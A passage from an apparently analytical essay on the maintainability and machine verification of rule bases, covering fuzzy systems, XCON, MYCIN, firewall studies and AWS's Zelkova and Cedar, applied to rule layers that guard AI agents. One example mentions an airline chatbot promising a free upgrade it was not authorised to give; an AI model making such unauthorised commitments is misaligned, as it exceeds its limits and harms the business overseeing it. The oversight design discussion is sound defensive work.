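He also argues that people believe rules are easier to understand than formulas out of habit instead of evidence, partly because nobody has an objective measure of how easy they are to understand. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own conclusion, which he supports with arguments and not with tests on readers. Nasiri and colleagues likewise call their hand-written rules "well interpretable" because people designed them, but they didn't test whether anyone could use the rules to predict the colour of a piece of cloth.

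### Measuring interpretability

Researchers have proposed many measures, which Alonso and colleagues sort into four groups by whether they concern readability or comprehensibility and whether they apply to the terms or the rules.

| | Terms | Whole rule base |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Number of inputs; number of terms | Number of rules; total number of conditions |
| Comprehensibility | How far automatic tuning has moved or reshaped the original curves | Whether the rules obey the logical laws a reader expects; how many rules apply to the same case |

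Most published measures of how easy a fuzzy rule base is to understand are only counts. The number of rules is the most widely used, probably because it is easy to calculate and everyone gets the same answer.

The Nauck index, one of the best-known combined measures, runs from 0 for the least interpretable systems to 1 for the most. Razak and colleagues describe it as the product of three numbers. The first is the number of possible outputs divided by the total number of conditions in the rules. The second falls as inputs are given more terms, and the third measures how well the terms cover the possible values. A classifier with four inputs, three terms for each and three possible outputs has a full grid of 81 rules with four conditions each, or 324 conditions. If the terms cover the values perfectly, its index is 3/324 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.005. With two terms per input, the grid has 16 rules and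 the index rises to 3/64 × 1 × 1 = 0.047, about ten times as high.

The index seems to capture a real effect of size. But if someone swapped the labels "low" and "high" on every curve, every reader would misunderstand every rule and the index would not change. Alonso and colleagues list some safeguards for meaning, including using at most nine terms for an input, and preferably three to five, keeping neighbouring terms distinct, and ensuring that in every possible case at least one rule holds to a degree of about 0.5 or more. The dyeing rules fail this last requirement for the 3% bath. Such criteria can expose some bad rule bases, but they cannot show that a particular reader understands "high" as the system defines it.

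### Do people find smaller rule bases easier to understand?

Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019) put this question to 25 people at a fuzzy-systems conference in Naples in 2017. They describe the work, published as *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, as the first user study of its kind. The participants ranked three versions of a program that identifies species of iris from four measurements of the flower. The flat version had a single table of rules. The parallel version split the measurements between two small tables and combined the results in a third. The serial version started with two measurements and added the others one at a time. Each version came on an A4 card showing its structure, curves and rules. The participants ranked one set of versions with two terms per input and another with three.

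| Version | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms, flat | 16 | 20% | 48% |
| Two terms, parallel | 12 | 76% | 8% |
| Two terms, serial | 12 | 8% | 56% |
| Three terms, flat | 81 | 20% | 60% |
| Three terms, parallel | 27 | 72% | 12% |
| Three terms, serial | 27 | 16% | 40% |

(The columns add up to more than 100% within each set, apparently because some participants gave ties.)

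The parallel version beat the serial one by a wide margin in both sets, although the two had the same number of rules, so the number of rules alone can't explain the rankings. The flat version also received more first places than the serial one, despite having 81 rules to the serial version's 27 in the larger set. Size still seems to have had some effect. In the smaller set, where the flat version had 16 rules and the serial one had 12, fewer people ranked the flat version last than the serial one, but in the larger set more did.

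The parallel version's advantage may come from keeping related measurements together. Two of the four iris measurements describe the sepals and two describe the petals. Two parallel tables can take one pair each, whereas a chain has to combine a petal measurement with a result about the sepals. The study did not test this explanation.

Participants also ranked how complex each version was to design. People who found the flat versions more interpretable also tended to find them less complex, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.41. The correlations were weaker and not statistically significant for the hierarchical versions, but with a sample of 25, this is only weak evidence that no link exists.

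A more basic limit is that the study measured opinions. All the participants were specialists, and none had to predict what a system would do with a given flower. People can find a diagram clear and still get its output wrong. The results are therefore evidence against using the number of rules to measure perceived interpretability, but they don't show how large a rule base can become before readers start to mispredict its output.

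### Attempts to keep rule bases understandable

The usual argument for hierarchical fuzzy systems is that they have fewer and shorter rules. In *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in A Recommendation System*, Razak, Abd Halim and colleagues (2019) use one for a career adviser that judges from five skill ratings whether a student should become a web programmer. Splitting one rule table into four cut the number of rules from 243 to 36. The new rules pass results to each other through quantities such as "Comb_skill 1", which combines a student's ability to develop websites with the ability to run a whole web project. The researchers count these quantities as extra information that makes the system more transparent, but a student might not find it clearer to be told that "Comb_skill 2" is medium.

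*Semantic interpretability in hierarchical fuzzy systems* (Magdalena, 2019) shows that reducing the number of rules improves interpretability only if the intermediate quantities mean something to the reader. The reader can then understand each table separately and combine them. Otherwise, the reader has to trace every intermediate result back to the original inputs, which means mentally reconstructing the large table. *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019), a review of three decades of work, reports that researchers had done little to understand such intermediate quantities.

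Another way to shrink a rule base is to delete rules. In rule selection, a program generates many possible subsets of the rules and scores each for accuracy and size. *A Review on the Interpretability-Accuracy Trade-Off* explains that the two goals conflict, so the search produces a range of compromises instead of one best system. A person then has to choose between, say, 20 rules with more errors and 60 with fewer. Some methods also reduce the number of inputs, but this can make the rules harder to understand. *Concise Fuzzy System Modeling Integrating Soft Subspace Clustering and Sparse Learning* (2019) criticises a system that merges its inputs into statistical composites, because the original features lose their physical meaning.

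Rule selection would be a dangerous way to simplify a safety layer. A rule that prevents an agent from deleting a customer database might apply once in a million actions. Dropping it would barely change average accuracy, so a program that rewards short rule bases would drop it early. A developer would have to protect such rules by hand or give rare disasters much more weight than common mistakes.

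A more promising approach is for an expert to choose the structure and then fit the numbers to data. In a follow-up to the dyeing study, *Fuzzy Pattern Trees as an Alternative to Rule-based Fuzzy Systems*, Nasiri, Fober and colleagues replaced the eight rules with a single expression. For most of the dyes, colour is deep if the temperature is high *and* a weighted mean of "concentration is high" and "time is high" is large, with more weight on concentration. A program then adjusted the weights and curves to fit 60 measurements. After this adjustment, the typical error for the blue dye was 1.79, compared with 3.55 for the hand-written rules, and the expressions were more accurate than those rules for all six dyes tested. The method suits dyeing because more heat, time or dye always pushes the result in the same direction. An airline's refund policy has exceptions and deadlines, so its outcomes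 don't follow such a simple pattern.

Recent work shows that a compact rule base can come close to the accuracy of opaque methods even on medical images. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) extracted 35 rules, each with at most six conditions, for telling normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract. The system cuts each image into 196 patches and compares each one with a small set of typical patches, called prototypes. A rule might classify a patch as abnormal if its similarity to one abnormal prototype is high and its similarity to a normal one is low. The system classifies the image as abnormal if at least half of its patches are abnormal.

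The rules scored 0.80 on one collection of images, against 0.83 for the best opaque classifier that used the same features. The score is the probability that the system rates a random abnormal image as more likely to be abnormal than a random normal one. Both scored 0.99 on another collection. These results used a network trained on images of the digestive tract. With a network trained on everyday photographs, the rules fell five to seven points behind.

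Thirty-five rules are enough for good accuracy, and anybody can read them in a few minutes. But "similarity" in their conditions means the distance between lists of 384 numbers that a neural network computes. A doctor can look at a rule's prototype and still not know whether the network matched the new patch to it by texture, colour or lighting. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.85 as the prototypes per class increased from 5 to 15, while the rules stayed the same length. Part of the complexity had moved from the rules into the definitions of their terms. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis leave testing the rules with clinicians to future work.

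### What carries over to rule layers

Much of the loss of interpretability in this research occurred when programs learned the rules or tuned the terms. Developers of rule layers usually write or approve their own rules, so they are producers in Hüllermeier's sense. His exception for small expert-written models covers a check like the one on the airline's refund function, but not an auditor who reads someone else's rules or an engineer who inherits them years later. The next section describes how large hand-written systems fared.

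Most symbolic checks also avoid blending. A flight status is either "flown" or not, and the outcome is either "refund" or "no refund", not a weighted average of the two. But yes-or-no rules still interact. A rule base with 500 rules contains 124,750 pairs (500 × 499 / 2), and a reader who wants to rule out conflicts by hand has to consider each pair or find a reason to skip it.

Structuring the rule base provides such reasons. If the 500 rules divide evenly among ten functions and no rule affects more than one function, only 12,250 pairs remain. Named intermediate facts also help, as Magdalena describes. An airline could define "trip partly flown" once, check that definition against its database, and use the phrase in every rule on refunds, cancellations and changes.

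The combination method matters even more. Suppose every rule can only block an action, and a single block is final. Rules then can't conflict, because none can cancel another. Someone who reads "block the refund if the customer has flown any part of the trip" knows what happens in that case without reading the other 499 rules, provided that the check runs and the status is correct. It is harder to tell whether an eligible customer will get a refund, because any of the 500 rules might block it. Adding rules can only make this kind of layer stricter, so it becomes harder to understand what the assistant will permit, but not what a given rule forbids.

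Exceptions remove this advantage. If 50 of the 500 rules are permissions that override blocks, such as a right to cancel within 24 hours of booking, then each of the other 450 rules holds only where no permission overrides it. A reader has up to 22,500 pairs of a block and a permission to consider, and must know which rule in each pair takes precedence, as with dyeing rules 2 and 6. The sceptic's second premise is therefore too broad, because it fits a flat list full of exceptions much better than a set of independent prohibitions.

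Gaps also take a different form in a rule layer, which needs no full grid because the developer can set a default for every case that no rule covers. If the default is to allow the action, a missing rule lets it go ahead without producing an odd number like the 11.6 for the 3% bath. Refusing by default is safer, but the developer then has to write a permission for everything the assistant should be able to do.

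Rule layers over language models have the same problem of meaning. A developer can keep a layer to ten short rules by putting the difficult part into a condition such as "the message is abusive" or "the customer has a valid reason". Like the 35 rules for medical images, such a layer is easy to read, but a reader cannot predict its verdicts without knowing how the system decides whether a message is abusive or a reason is valid.

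## What happened to large hand-written rule bases in use

A company that relies on hand-written rules for years usually ends up with a large rule base maintained by people who did not write it. One of the best-documented cases is XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to configure the computers it sold.

### XCON and its 10,000 rules

Digital's customers could choose from hundreds of parts, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined incompatible ones. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* reports that technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and that many attempts to automate the work had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program, which he called R1 and Digital renamed XCON. It added missing parts to an order and drew diagrams showing technicians where each part went.

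*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program's rules fired. The program kept a set of facts about the order, such as which cabinets still had room. In each cycle it found all the rules whose conditions matched the facts, chose one and carried out its actions, which changed the facts and let other rules match. Several rules matched in almost every cycle, and the choice between them often made no difference. When it did, the program relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one match used all the facts of another plus at least one more, the program chose the match with more facts.

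Most people would read an exception this way, so XCON avoided the confusion that the weighted average caused in the dyeing system. But the preference also means that a new rule can stop an old one from running in some cases, even though nobody has edited the old one. Suppose one rule puts the next circuit board in any free slot that fits it. A programmer later adds a rule that sends the board to another cabinet if the same conditions hold and the current cabinet's panel is full. The first rule then no longer runs when the panel is full.

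McDermott drew 480 rules about configuration from Digital's experts. Of these, 96 started a subtask and 384 extended a partly finished layout. He concluded that refining and extending such a system was "quite easy". The version that Digital received was larger, because it also had general rules for using the configuration rules, and it kept growing:

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980, on delivery | about 750 |
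| About a year later | about 1,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

The first three figures are from Polit, and the last is from a University of Auckland course text, *Configuring the Computer System*. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen give the 1987 figure in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) and also report that about half the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 12 changed rules every working day. They considered the program's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly difficult to change.

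XCON grew as Digital extended it to new machines and options, not because anyone tried to cover every possible combination. A rule base can therefore become too large for one person to follow even without growing exponentially.

In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (1991), Yen, Juang and MacGregor trace much of the difficulty to rules whose purpose nobody had stated clearly. The Auckland text reproduces an example from XCON, a rule with 14 conditions and five actions that places a disk drive in a cabinet. Six of the conditions control the order of work or track its progress. One of these requires that no cabinet of a different type has an unused disk space. It makes the program fill those other cabinets first and has nothing to do with whether the drive fits. In the published version, a comment explains each condition. Without the comments, an engineer might delete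 this condition as irrelevant, and XCON would start using new cabinets while the old ones still had room.

Digital responded by designing a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and rewriting XCON in it. Programmers using RIME grouped rules by subproblem and stated each rule's job, such as proposing a next step or ruling one out. In the original XCON, a reader had to infer this from the rules' conditions. Soloway and colleagues assessed the rewritten program while Digital was still working on it, so their paper covers its potential but not how well it held up over time.

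Yen and colleagues later built a language in which programmers also state how the program should choose between competing procedures. Its default setting still breaks any remaining tie in favour of the procedure defined last.

XCON was also hard to hand over, even though its rules were readable. Most of the Digital engineers who inherited it had no expertise in AI, and none knew its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. XCON had only about 1,000 rules at the time, so its size was not the main problem. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for this work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

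### MYCIN and the reasons missing from its rules

Stanford researchers built the program MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections and recommend drugs. It never entered routine use in hospitals, so it offers no evidence about how a rule base holds up over years of use. However, William Clancey tested its rules in an unusually demanding way by trying to teach medical students with them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper, explains what the students could not learn from the rules.

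One of MYCIN's rules is "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone can understand this, but the rule base does not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason, but a doctor whose young patient might die of the infection needs the reason to see that stained teeth are the lesser harm and prescribe the drug anyway.

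Clancey's other main example is a rule about alcoholism with five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, the rule gives some support to two kinds of bacteria as the cause. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but it affected which questions doctors saw, because MYCIN checked the conditions in turn and prompted the doctor for any missing information. The age condition comes fourth, before the one about drinking, so that doctors are never asked whether a small child drinks. If an engineer swapped those two conditions, the program could ask doctors that question.

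The age condition rests on the authors' assumption that children are not alcoholics, but a reader could also mistake it for medical evidence that alcoholism makes these infections more likely only in adults. The rule has no label to distinguish an assumption about society from a finding about disease.

The order of the first three conditions reflects a medical strategy, which is to establish that the patient has meningitis before asking what type it is. But the order in which MYCIN tried different rules depended on when people had entered them into the system. A student watching the program ask about crowded housing before alcohol might look for a medical reason that didn't exist.

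Clancey and a colleague reorganised the rules in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which represented the strategy separately. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for. They were lucky that those authors were available, and even their help might not have been enough, because Clancey found that doctors very often cannot explain why the rules they follow are correct.

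MYCIN nevertheless solved problems well. Clancey notes that one of its terms, "significance", gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. This vagueness made the rules harder to understand and modify but did not stop the program from reaching correct answers. His study is therefore evidence that the rules were hard to explain and revise, not that they were wrong.

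### Firewalls, where rules decide what may pass

A firewall allows or blocks traffic between computer networks according to rules that an administrator writes. It is the closest precedent for a rule layer because it only filters traffic and does not produce it. Companies keep their firewall rules secret, so for years most of the evidence about the quality of those rules was anecdotal.

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined rule sets from 37 organisations' firewalls. Wool did not know what each organisation wanted to allow, so he defined an error as a violation of well-established security practice. Examples include letting every kind of traffic in from outside and letting administrators control the firewall over unencrypted connections. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated this with a larger sample. Both studies relate the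 number of errors to a measure of complexity, *C*. In the formulas below, "objects" are named groups of network addresses that the rules refer to, and *i* is the number of networks connected to the firewall.

| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 Check Point | 54 Check Point, 30 Cisco |
| Years of collection | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Types of error | 12 | 36 |
| Complexity *C* | rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2 | Check Point: rules × *i* + objects; Cisco: lines in the configuration file − 50 |
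| Predicted errors | ln(*C*) + 1.5 | 8 log₁₀(*C*) − 10 |
| Prediction for *C* = 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Prediction for *C* = 1,000 | 8 | 14 |

In the first study, nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the rule sets, and almost 80% of the rule sets let in any kind of traffic from outside. In the second, more than 60% of the rule sets had a rule that let some source send any kind of traffic to any destination. All the rule sets with three errors or fewer in the first study had a complexity below 100, but two others below 100 had at least six errors.

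Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage. He recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one.

However, some of the correlation would appear even if administrators took equal care over every rule. Wool counted each type of error at most once per rule set, so a large rule set has more chances to contain it. If every rule had a 1% chance of a particular mistake, about 10% of sets with 10 rules would contain it, compared with 63% of sets with 100 rules. The studies therefore do not establish that people write worse rules in large rule sets. The distinction hardly matters for the company's security, since an attacker may need only one opening.

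The samples may also exaggerate the problem. The rule sets came from organisations willing to pay for an audit or for auditing software, and Wool co-founded a company that sells such software. On the other hand, counting only violations of general practice misses any rule that contradicts what a particular company wanted.

One of the commonest errors shows how a short rule can mislead. A rule that lets employees connect to "Any" destination looks like permission to use the internet. But "Any" also includes the company's own public servers, and the rule often gives those servers free access to the internal network too. An administrator can make the rule safe by adding narrower rules that block the unwanted connections. These firewalls obey the first rule that matches, so the narrower rules work only if they come above the broad one. (A program can find many errors of this kind, as the next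 section describes.)

Better default settings reduced errors more than other software improvements did. The first study found an average of 9.63 errors on older versions of the Check Point product and 7.17 on newer ones, whose default settings avoided several of the errors. Companies that upgraded but kept their old rules still had the old errors. The second study counted only errors in rules that administrators wrote themselves and found no significant improvement in later versions from either manufacturer.

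### Which of these problems rule layers share

The order in which a layer's rules run matters if they can rewrite text, but not if they can only block it. Suppose an airline has one rule that removes booking numbers from replies to protect privacy, and another that uses the booking number in a reply to check whether a promised refund is allowed. If the privacy rule runs first, the refund rule has no number to look up.

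A layer made only of prohibitions would also avoid the type of error Wool counted most, a permission that allowed too much. A layer that blocks by default and relies on permissions has the same weakness as a firewall, because each new permission can let through something that should be blocked.

Exceptions are harder to avoid because they come from the policy, so rewriting the rules in another language does not remove them. XCON's method of choosing the more specific rule would settle some conflicts, but not the one between τ-bench's two cancellation rules, because neither is a special case of the other. Someone at the airline has to decide which takes precedence and write the decision down.

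Rules whose purpose is unrecorded are at least as much of a problem in rule layers as they were in XCON and MYCIN. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a free upgrade, and a developer responds by blocking every reply that contains the word "upgrade". Two years later the airline uses a different model, and the developer has left. The rule now stops the chatbot from answering ordinary questions about upgrades, but nobody wants to delete it without knowing what it prevents. Writing down the incident beside the rule would have taken a minute. Such notes go out of date, since the program runs correctly whether or not they are true, but Clancey's experience suggests that recovering the reasons later takes much more work.

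The evidence that having many authors causes errors is weaker. Wool (2004) found the most errors in firewalls running on Sun computers and suggested that these had longer histories and more administrators, but he did not measure either. Having many authors could plausibly cause errors in a rule layer too. For example, an airline's fraud team might use "customer" for the person who paid, while its service team uses it for the person who flies. Each team's rules would make sense alone, but a check that combined them could refuse a refund to the person entitled to it.

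How often rules need revision depends on what they describe. XCON's rules described Digital's products, which kept changing. A check on refunds needs revision when the airline changes its policy, its database or the functions its agent can use. Rules about wording probably need revision more often, because customers and attackers find new phrasings and each new model writes differently.

A small set of prohibitions on an agent's functions avoids some of the problems that made XCON hard to maintain. A long list of text filters, with exemptions that several teams have added over the years, would have nearly all of them.

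### Rule bases that stayed useful

XCON is also the best evidence against the sceptic. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. According to the Auckland text, Digital itself claimed about $40 million. These estimates are rough, but Digital probably would not have kept revising thousands of rules a year if the program did not work.

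XCON was hard to maintain, but earlier attempts to automate the task had failed altogether. Some of the maintenance work that people blame on its rules would have arisen with any method, because any program that configures computers has to change when the computers do.

But XCON may be unusual in having survived. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe a rule-based system that turned astronomers' proposals into the detailed parameters planners needed. They call it one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. If they were right, most rule bases of the period never lasted long enough to have maintenance problems.

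XCON's success counts against the sceptic's first premise, that trust in rules rests on people reading them. Digital could trust the program because of its results, without needing anyone to understand all 6,200 rules. When XCON left out a cable, a technician assembling the computer could notice, and the maintainers could then correct the rules.

A rule layer that guards against rare harms gets much less of this feedback. Digital could tolerate the 1,600 to 4,000 faulty configurations implied by 95–98% accuracy over 80,000 orders, because people could find and fix them. But if an airline's check wrongly approves a refund, the customer has no reason to complain, and the payment may look like any other in the accounts.

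## Checking a rule base by machine instead of by reading it

A program can search the rules for cases in which they would allow a wrongful refund, before any customer receives one. If it checks every possible case and finds no wrongful refund, people can trust the rules on that point without reading them all. The sceptic's first premise, that trust in a rule layer depends on people reading its rules, would then be false.

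Researchers tried checking rules by machine while XCON was still small. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The program took the rules for one decision, listed every combination of the values in their conditions, and recorded which rules applied to each combination. If two rules applied to the same combination and gave different answers, they conflicted. If they gave the same answer, one of them might be redundant. If no rule applied, the experts might have forgotten a case.

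Listing every combination works only for small groups of rules. Forty yes-or-no conditions have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a condition on a number, such as the hours since booking, may have no complete list of values. Modern checkers use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, truth values and similar data can all be true at once. The solver treats each comparison, such as "hours ≤ 24", as a yes-or-no condition. It searches for a combination of answers that makes the whole formula true, and checks whether any actual numbers fit those answers. If none do, it finds which answers conflict and skips every other combination with the same conflict, so it rarely has to try more than a tiny fraction of them.

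To prove that a rule base never does something, a developer has the solver search for a case in which it does. The solver either finds such a case, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

### Four refund rules, checked step by step

Suppose an airline's refund check uses four facts about a booking:

- *h*, the number of hours since the customer booked
- *k*, the number of flights in the trip that the customer has flown
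- *c*, which is true if the airline has cancelled a flight in the trip
- *f*, which is true if the ticket is flexible

The developers begin with three permissions:

- **24-hour rule:** refund if *h* ≤ 24
- **Cancelled-flight rule:** refund if *c*
- **Flexible-ticket rule:** refund if *f* and *k* = 0

The check refuses a refund unless at least one permission applies. Writing ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", this gives

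refund = (*h* ≤ 24) ∨ *c* ∨ (*f* ∧ *k* = 0).

The airline's policy forbids its assistant to refund a trip the customer has partly flown. To test this, a developer uses the solver to check whether "refund" and *k* ≥ 1 can both be true. The developer must also give the solver background facts, such as that *h* cannot be negative, or it may return impossible bookings.

The solver might return *h* = 10, *k* = 1, *c* = false, *f* = false. The *τ-bench* policy contains the same clash. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but the 24-hour rule doesn't exclude flown trips as the flexible-ticket rule does.

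The developer changes the 24-hour rule to *h* ≤ 24 ∧ *k* = 0 and asks again. This time the solver returns *h* = 200, *k* = 1, *c* = true, *f* = false. The customer flew out, and the airline then cancelled the flight home. It isn't obvious that this refund would be wrong, since the customer may well be owed money for the second flight. Someone at the airline has to decide. Suppose they decide that staff should handle such cases and the assistant should pay nothing. The developer then restores the original 24-hour rule and adds a prohibition that overrides every permission:

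refund = ((*h* ≤ 24) ∨ *c* ∨ (*f* ∧ *k* = 0)) ∧ ¬(*k* ≥ 1).

Now the solver finds no case in which "refund" and *k* ≥ 1 are both true, because the last part of the formula requires *k* to be less than 1. The result covers every possible number of hours. It would still hold if someone added 500 more permissions, since none of them could affect that last part.

A check that refused everyone would pass this test too, so the developer needs to ask some other questions about the finished rules.

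| Question | What the solver looks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a permission and the prohibition apply to the same booking? | ((*h* ≤ 24) ∨ *c* ∨ (*f* ∧ *k* = 0)) ∧ *k* ≥ 1 | Yes, for example *h* = 10, *k* = 1; the prohibition wins |
| Does the flexible-ticket rule ever make a difference? | *f* ∧ *k* = 0 ∧ *h* > 24 ∧ ¬*c* | Yes, for example a flexible ticket bought 100 hours ago |
| Is there a booking that no rule covers? | *h* > 24 ∧ ¬*c* ∧ ¬*f* ∧ *k* = 0 | Yes, an ordinary ticket bought 100 hours ago; the check refuses by default |
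| Can the check refuse someone who booked within 24 hours and has not flown? | *h* ≤ 24 ∧ *k* = 0 ∧ ¬refund | No |

These questions test for contradictions, useless rules, gaps and wrongful refusals. An overlap or a gap isn't necessarily a mistake, so a person has to judge the cases the solver returns. A similar search could find the firewall rules in Wool's studies that opened an internal network because an administrator had written "Any".

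### Zelkova and access to Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other organisations, which write policies stating who may use each resource. As in the finished refund check, AWS refuses a request by default, an "allow" statement can permit it, and a "deny" statement overrides any permission. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe a tool called Zelkova in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova translates these policies into formulas and passes them to SMT solvers.

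One example is a university folder that contains an exam and its answers. The policy lets everyone read the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Although this sounds sensible, it lets people outside the university read the answers, because "everyone" includes them and they are not in the group of students. Zelkova can compare this policy with one that names exactly who should have access, and show that the two differ.

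Users can state a property for Zelkova by writing a second policy that sets the most access anyone should have. For the university, the second policy could allow reading only from the university's own network. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy permits any request that the second one does not.

In another example, a message queue should accept messages only from one named source. AWS's policy language has two similar ways to write this condition, but one of them also counts as true when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages. The two policies differ by a single prefix, and a reader who doesn't know what it means would probably think they were the same rule. Zelkova marks the policy that lets anyone send messages as open to the world and the other as closed.

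Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS initially ran it up to tens of millions of times a day, and by 2026 was running it a billion times a day (Torlak, 2026, *SymCert*).

Zelkova's answers are only reliable if it translates policies into formulas correctly. Torlak describes the translation as sound but not complete, which means Zelkova should not miss a violation but may report one that could never occur. Zelkova can also return "unknown" if a policy contains something it cannot handle or the solvers run out of time, and a careful user has to treat that as a failure.

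A larger gap is that Zelkova analyses policies one at a time, whereas AWS often combines several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace in account 111 requests photos in account 222. The photos' policy grants access to all of account 111, and a policy inside account 111 passes that access on to Ace, so AWS allows the request. But the photos' policy does not name Ace, so Ace appears to have no access when that policy is analysed alone. An auditor who combined the separate results would miss Ace's access to the photos.

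Barnett and colleagues built a model of how AWS combines policies, and it matched the real software on all of about 1,500 test cases. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation. It got two unusual cases wrong, so AWS corrected the documentation. The tests cover the ways policies can combine, but the team assumed that Zelkova analyzes each individual policy correctly. Any proof that uses the model relies on that assumption and is subject to the limits of the tests.

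### What AWS has proved about Cedar

AWS also designed a newer policy language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) write in *Cedar* that the language leaves out features such as general loops so that a solver can, in principle, settle every question about a policy. In their tests, translating and answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

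AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how machine checking helps with maintenance. A photo-sharing site has one long rule that lets people view their own photos and anyone's public ones. A developer splits it into three shorter rules. One lets owners view their photos, one lets everybody view image files, and one forbids access to private files. The new version is easier to read, but the tool reports that it permits fewer requests than the old one, because the prohibition stops owners from seeing their private photos. The developer replaces the prohibition with an exception in the rule on image files, and the tool proves that the old and new versions allow exactly the same requests.

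Nobody had to write a property for this check, because the old rules served as the specification. It would have suited XCON, where about half the rules changed every year. However, any mistake in the old rules would have passed into the new ones. The tool can also find permissions that add nothing, conditions that can never hold, and permissions that a prohibition always overrides.

Cedar's developers have also proved properties of the software that applies the rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes their model of this software, written in the language of the Lean proof checker. They proved, among other things, that Cedar denies any request that a rule prohibits or that no rule permits, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the answer. Customers run a separate program, which is in a different language and about nine times as long as the model.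 To check that program, the team sends millions of random inputs to both versions every day and compares the results. The team found four bugs while working on the proofs and another 21 through random testing. Six of the 21 came from tests of the parser, the code that reads the rules, for which the team had no Lean model.

AWS's proofs apply to the Lean model. Random testing gives strong evidence, but not a proof, that the production software matches that model. AWS therefore goes too far when it writes that its proofs ensure that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production".

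Torlak extended the proofs to the analysis tools, showing that five kinds of Cedar analysis neither miss a violation nor report a false one. The result holds if the solver is correct and the data is well formed, for example if no group is a member of itself. Building and proving the shared components took about 660 hours, and the five analyses then took one working day. Most of the work of proof may therefore fall on whoever builds the policy language, not on each company that writes rules in it.

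Even with these proofs, developers have to know that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error while running. If someone misspells a field name in a prohibition on refunds, Cedar treats a request as though the prohibition didn't exist. Cedar's validator can catch the mistake beforehand, but only if developers run it and give it an accurate description of their data.

### Can people tell what a policy permits?

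An administrator who can't tell what a policy allows may not know which properties to check. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested how well people read AWS policies. Their 41 participants, graduate students and current or former software engineers, rated their experience with such policies at about 3 out of 5 on average.

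One task was to audit a policy in which several narrow rules distracted from a broad one that opened every storage folder. The other was to compare two versions of a policy and list what access the change added and removed. Participants did each task first by reading the raw policies and then with a tool called PolicySummarizer.

| Question | Correct from raw policies | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
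| What can people access under this policy? | 61.0% | 100% |
| What is one example of access outside the intended folder? | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| What access did the change add? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| What access did the change remove? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The two versions in the comparison task were worded differently but allowed exactly the same requests, so the right answer to both questions about the change was "none". Most participants reading the raw policies got this wrong. The task involved only two policies, short enough to study in a few minutes, so rules can be hard to understand even when there aren't thousands of them.

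PolicySummarizer first computes an exact pattern that describes everything a policy allows. Such patterns can be unreadable. The one for a policy that made a musician's songs and lyrics public had more than 4,000 characters. A language model then shortens the exact pattern. The tool counts how many possible file names match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If this score is too low, users get the exact pattern instead of the short one.

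The check is necessary because the language model's short pattern was exactly right for 497 of 546 AWS policies but had almost nothing in common with the real permissions for 27 others. The user chooses the minimum score, and Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect score when mistakes would be serious. Even a perfect score covers only names up to a set length, which was 100 characters in the AWS tests.

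The gains in the user study are probably real but may be smaller than they look. Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already studied. The researchers estimated that a second attempt alone could have raised the score on the hardest question from 39% to about 70%, still well below 93%. But this estimate is based on how much 12 people improved on a different question. The participants also didn't necessarily manage cloud access for a living. And a tool that only reported "these policies are equivalent" would have answered both questions about the change.

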